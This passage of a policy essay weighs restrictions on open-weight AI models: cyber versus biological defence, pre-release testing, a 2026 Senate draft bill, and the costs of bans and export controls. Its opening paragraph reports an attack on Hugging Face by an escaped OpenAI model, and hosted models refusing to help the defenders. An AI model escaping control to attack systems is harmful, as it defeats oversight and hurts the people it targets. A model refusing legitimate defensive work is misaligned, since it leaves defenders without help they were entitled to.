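The attack on Hugging Face best supports the signatories' position. Its defenders finished their investigation with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, after American hosted models refused to help. The attacker was an escaped OpenAI model, so restricting open weights would have hindered only the defenders. The case was unusual, however, and a human attacker would also want a model that doesn't refuse.

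Software does give defenders one large advantage. A company that finds a hole in its own program can fix it for every customer, and the attacker then has to find another. But defenders have to find nearly all the holes, and an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has ten, and a model gives the company a 90% chance of finding each. The company will find all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If a better model raises the chance to 99%, that figure rises to about 90%. So if attackers find whatever is left, a very good model could leave them almost nothing to use, where a fairly good one may leave them plenty.

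Real programs are more complicated, and Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox showed that a fix works only once people install it. A browser that updates itself within days benefits more from a model that finds security flaws than a hospital whose machines go years without an update.

Biological attacks look much harder to defend against. Amodei gives Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, as the best case for a defence, and still considers it a multi-year effort. Companies had to test the vaccines, make them in huge quantities and get them to people. AI might shorten the laboratory work, but vaccines can't be distributed like a software update. If a model could really help a novice make a pandemic virus, the risk of releasing it would outweigh the benefit of giving it to every doctor in the world.

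Whether wide access favours attackers or defenders therefore seems to depend on the field. It may well favour defenders in cybersecurity, at least those who update their software quickly, and is likely to favour attackers in biology. A company could also give defenders earlier access by letting vetted security teams use a less restricted hosted version of the model for some months before it published the weights.

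### Testing before release

Amodei proposes testing every sufficiently capable model for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, whether it is open or closed and wherever it comes from. The duty would fall on the developer. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Judgments about whether open models are more dangerous would then rest on test results rather than general opinions about openness.

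Of these measures, testing comes closest to dealing with the main difficulty, because it happens while the developer still has the only copy. It can also leave most open models unaffected. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment. They found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly.

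If testers miss a danger in a hosted model, the company can add a filter or withdraw the model, but a developer can't recall published weights. Suppose testers miss a dangerous ability only one time in twenty. If developers submit 20 open models that each have such an ability, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testers would also have to remove each model's refusals before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

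Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might take part on biological weapons. Webster gives some reason to think Beijing wouldn't object in principle, since a key Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Agreeing on the test and letting foreigners see the results would be much harder.

### The Senate draft

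In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give such tests legal force in the United States. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. The bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws.

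John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to test their models. The main dispute was over who should run the tests, and the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have. No text was public by September 14.

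The bill would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If the final text defines these as the capabilities of the best current models, an open model three months behind might never qualify, even if its abilities would have led officials to block a closed model in the spring. A fixed level of danger would be a better threshold for open-weight models, because they would eventually reach it.

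A company could challenge a decision in federal court, but it would have to bring the case itself, whereas the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion would have required the government to go to court. The larger gap is that Moonshot could publish a model in Beijing regardless of the US government's view of the test results. The United States could then only forbid American companies to host or use the model. This would again be a ban on distribution, although with better grounds than the publisher's nationality.

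Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests a way to rely less on bans. He wants the American government to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority, so that China doesn't dominate the supply. Clipper was also an attempt to get people to choose a product the government considered safer, but its buyers had no reason to want escrow. Most businesses wouldn't miss detailed knowledge of virology and would happily use a free model without it if the model was good at everything else, though anyone who wanted that knowledge would choose another model.

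### Which controls could work, and what a ban would cost

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after developers have lost control of them, but only at the right chokepoints. Large orders of chips are a better candidate than the model file, which is not a chokepoint. Cloud companies are another, at least for users without their own hardware.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on the models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. In practice, a ban would probably apply to American hosts and businesses, and a government could implement it to that extent. It would mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong. The Atlantic Council points out that American start-ups and researchers regularly use open models, and they would have to pay more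 for closed models or settle for weaker American open ones.

Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have kept the cars out and raised prices. It expects a ban to invite retaliation and give American companies less reason to innovate. The comparison is fair for price, but it leaves out the risk that a model could help someone make a virus. It is therefore a stronger argument against banning Chinese models in general than against banning one that has failed a test.

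Foreign users would be hurt too. An Indian start-up that runs K3 on Amazon's servers would lose that service because of an American law, although neither the start-up nor the model is American. It could move to an Indian or European host, and might choose one from the start next time. The June directive has already had some of this effect. An article in Lawfare describes a loss of trust among AI users worldwide that will be hard to repair, and quotes the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertising its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers abroad to use open-weight models to "control their fate".
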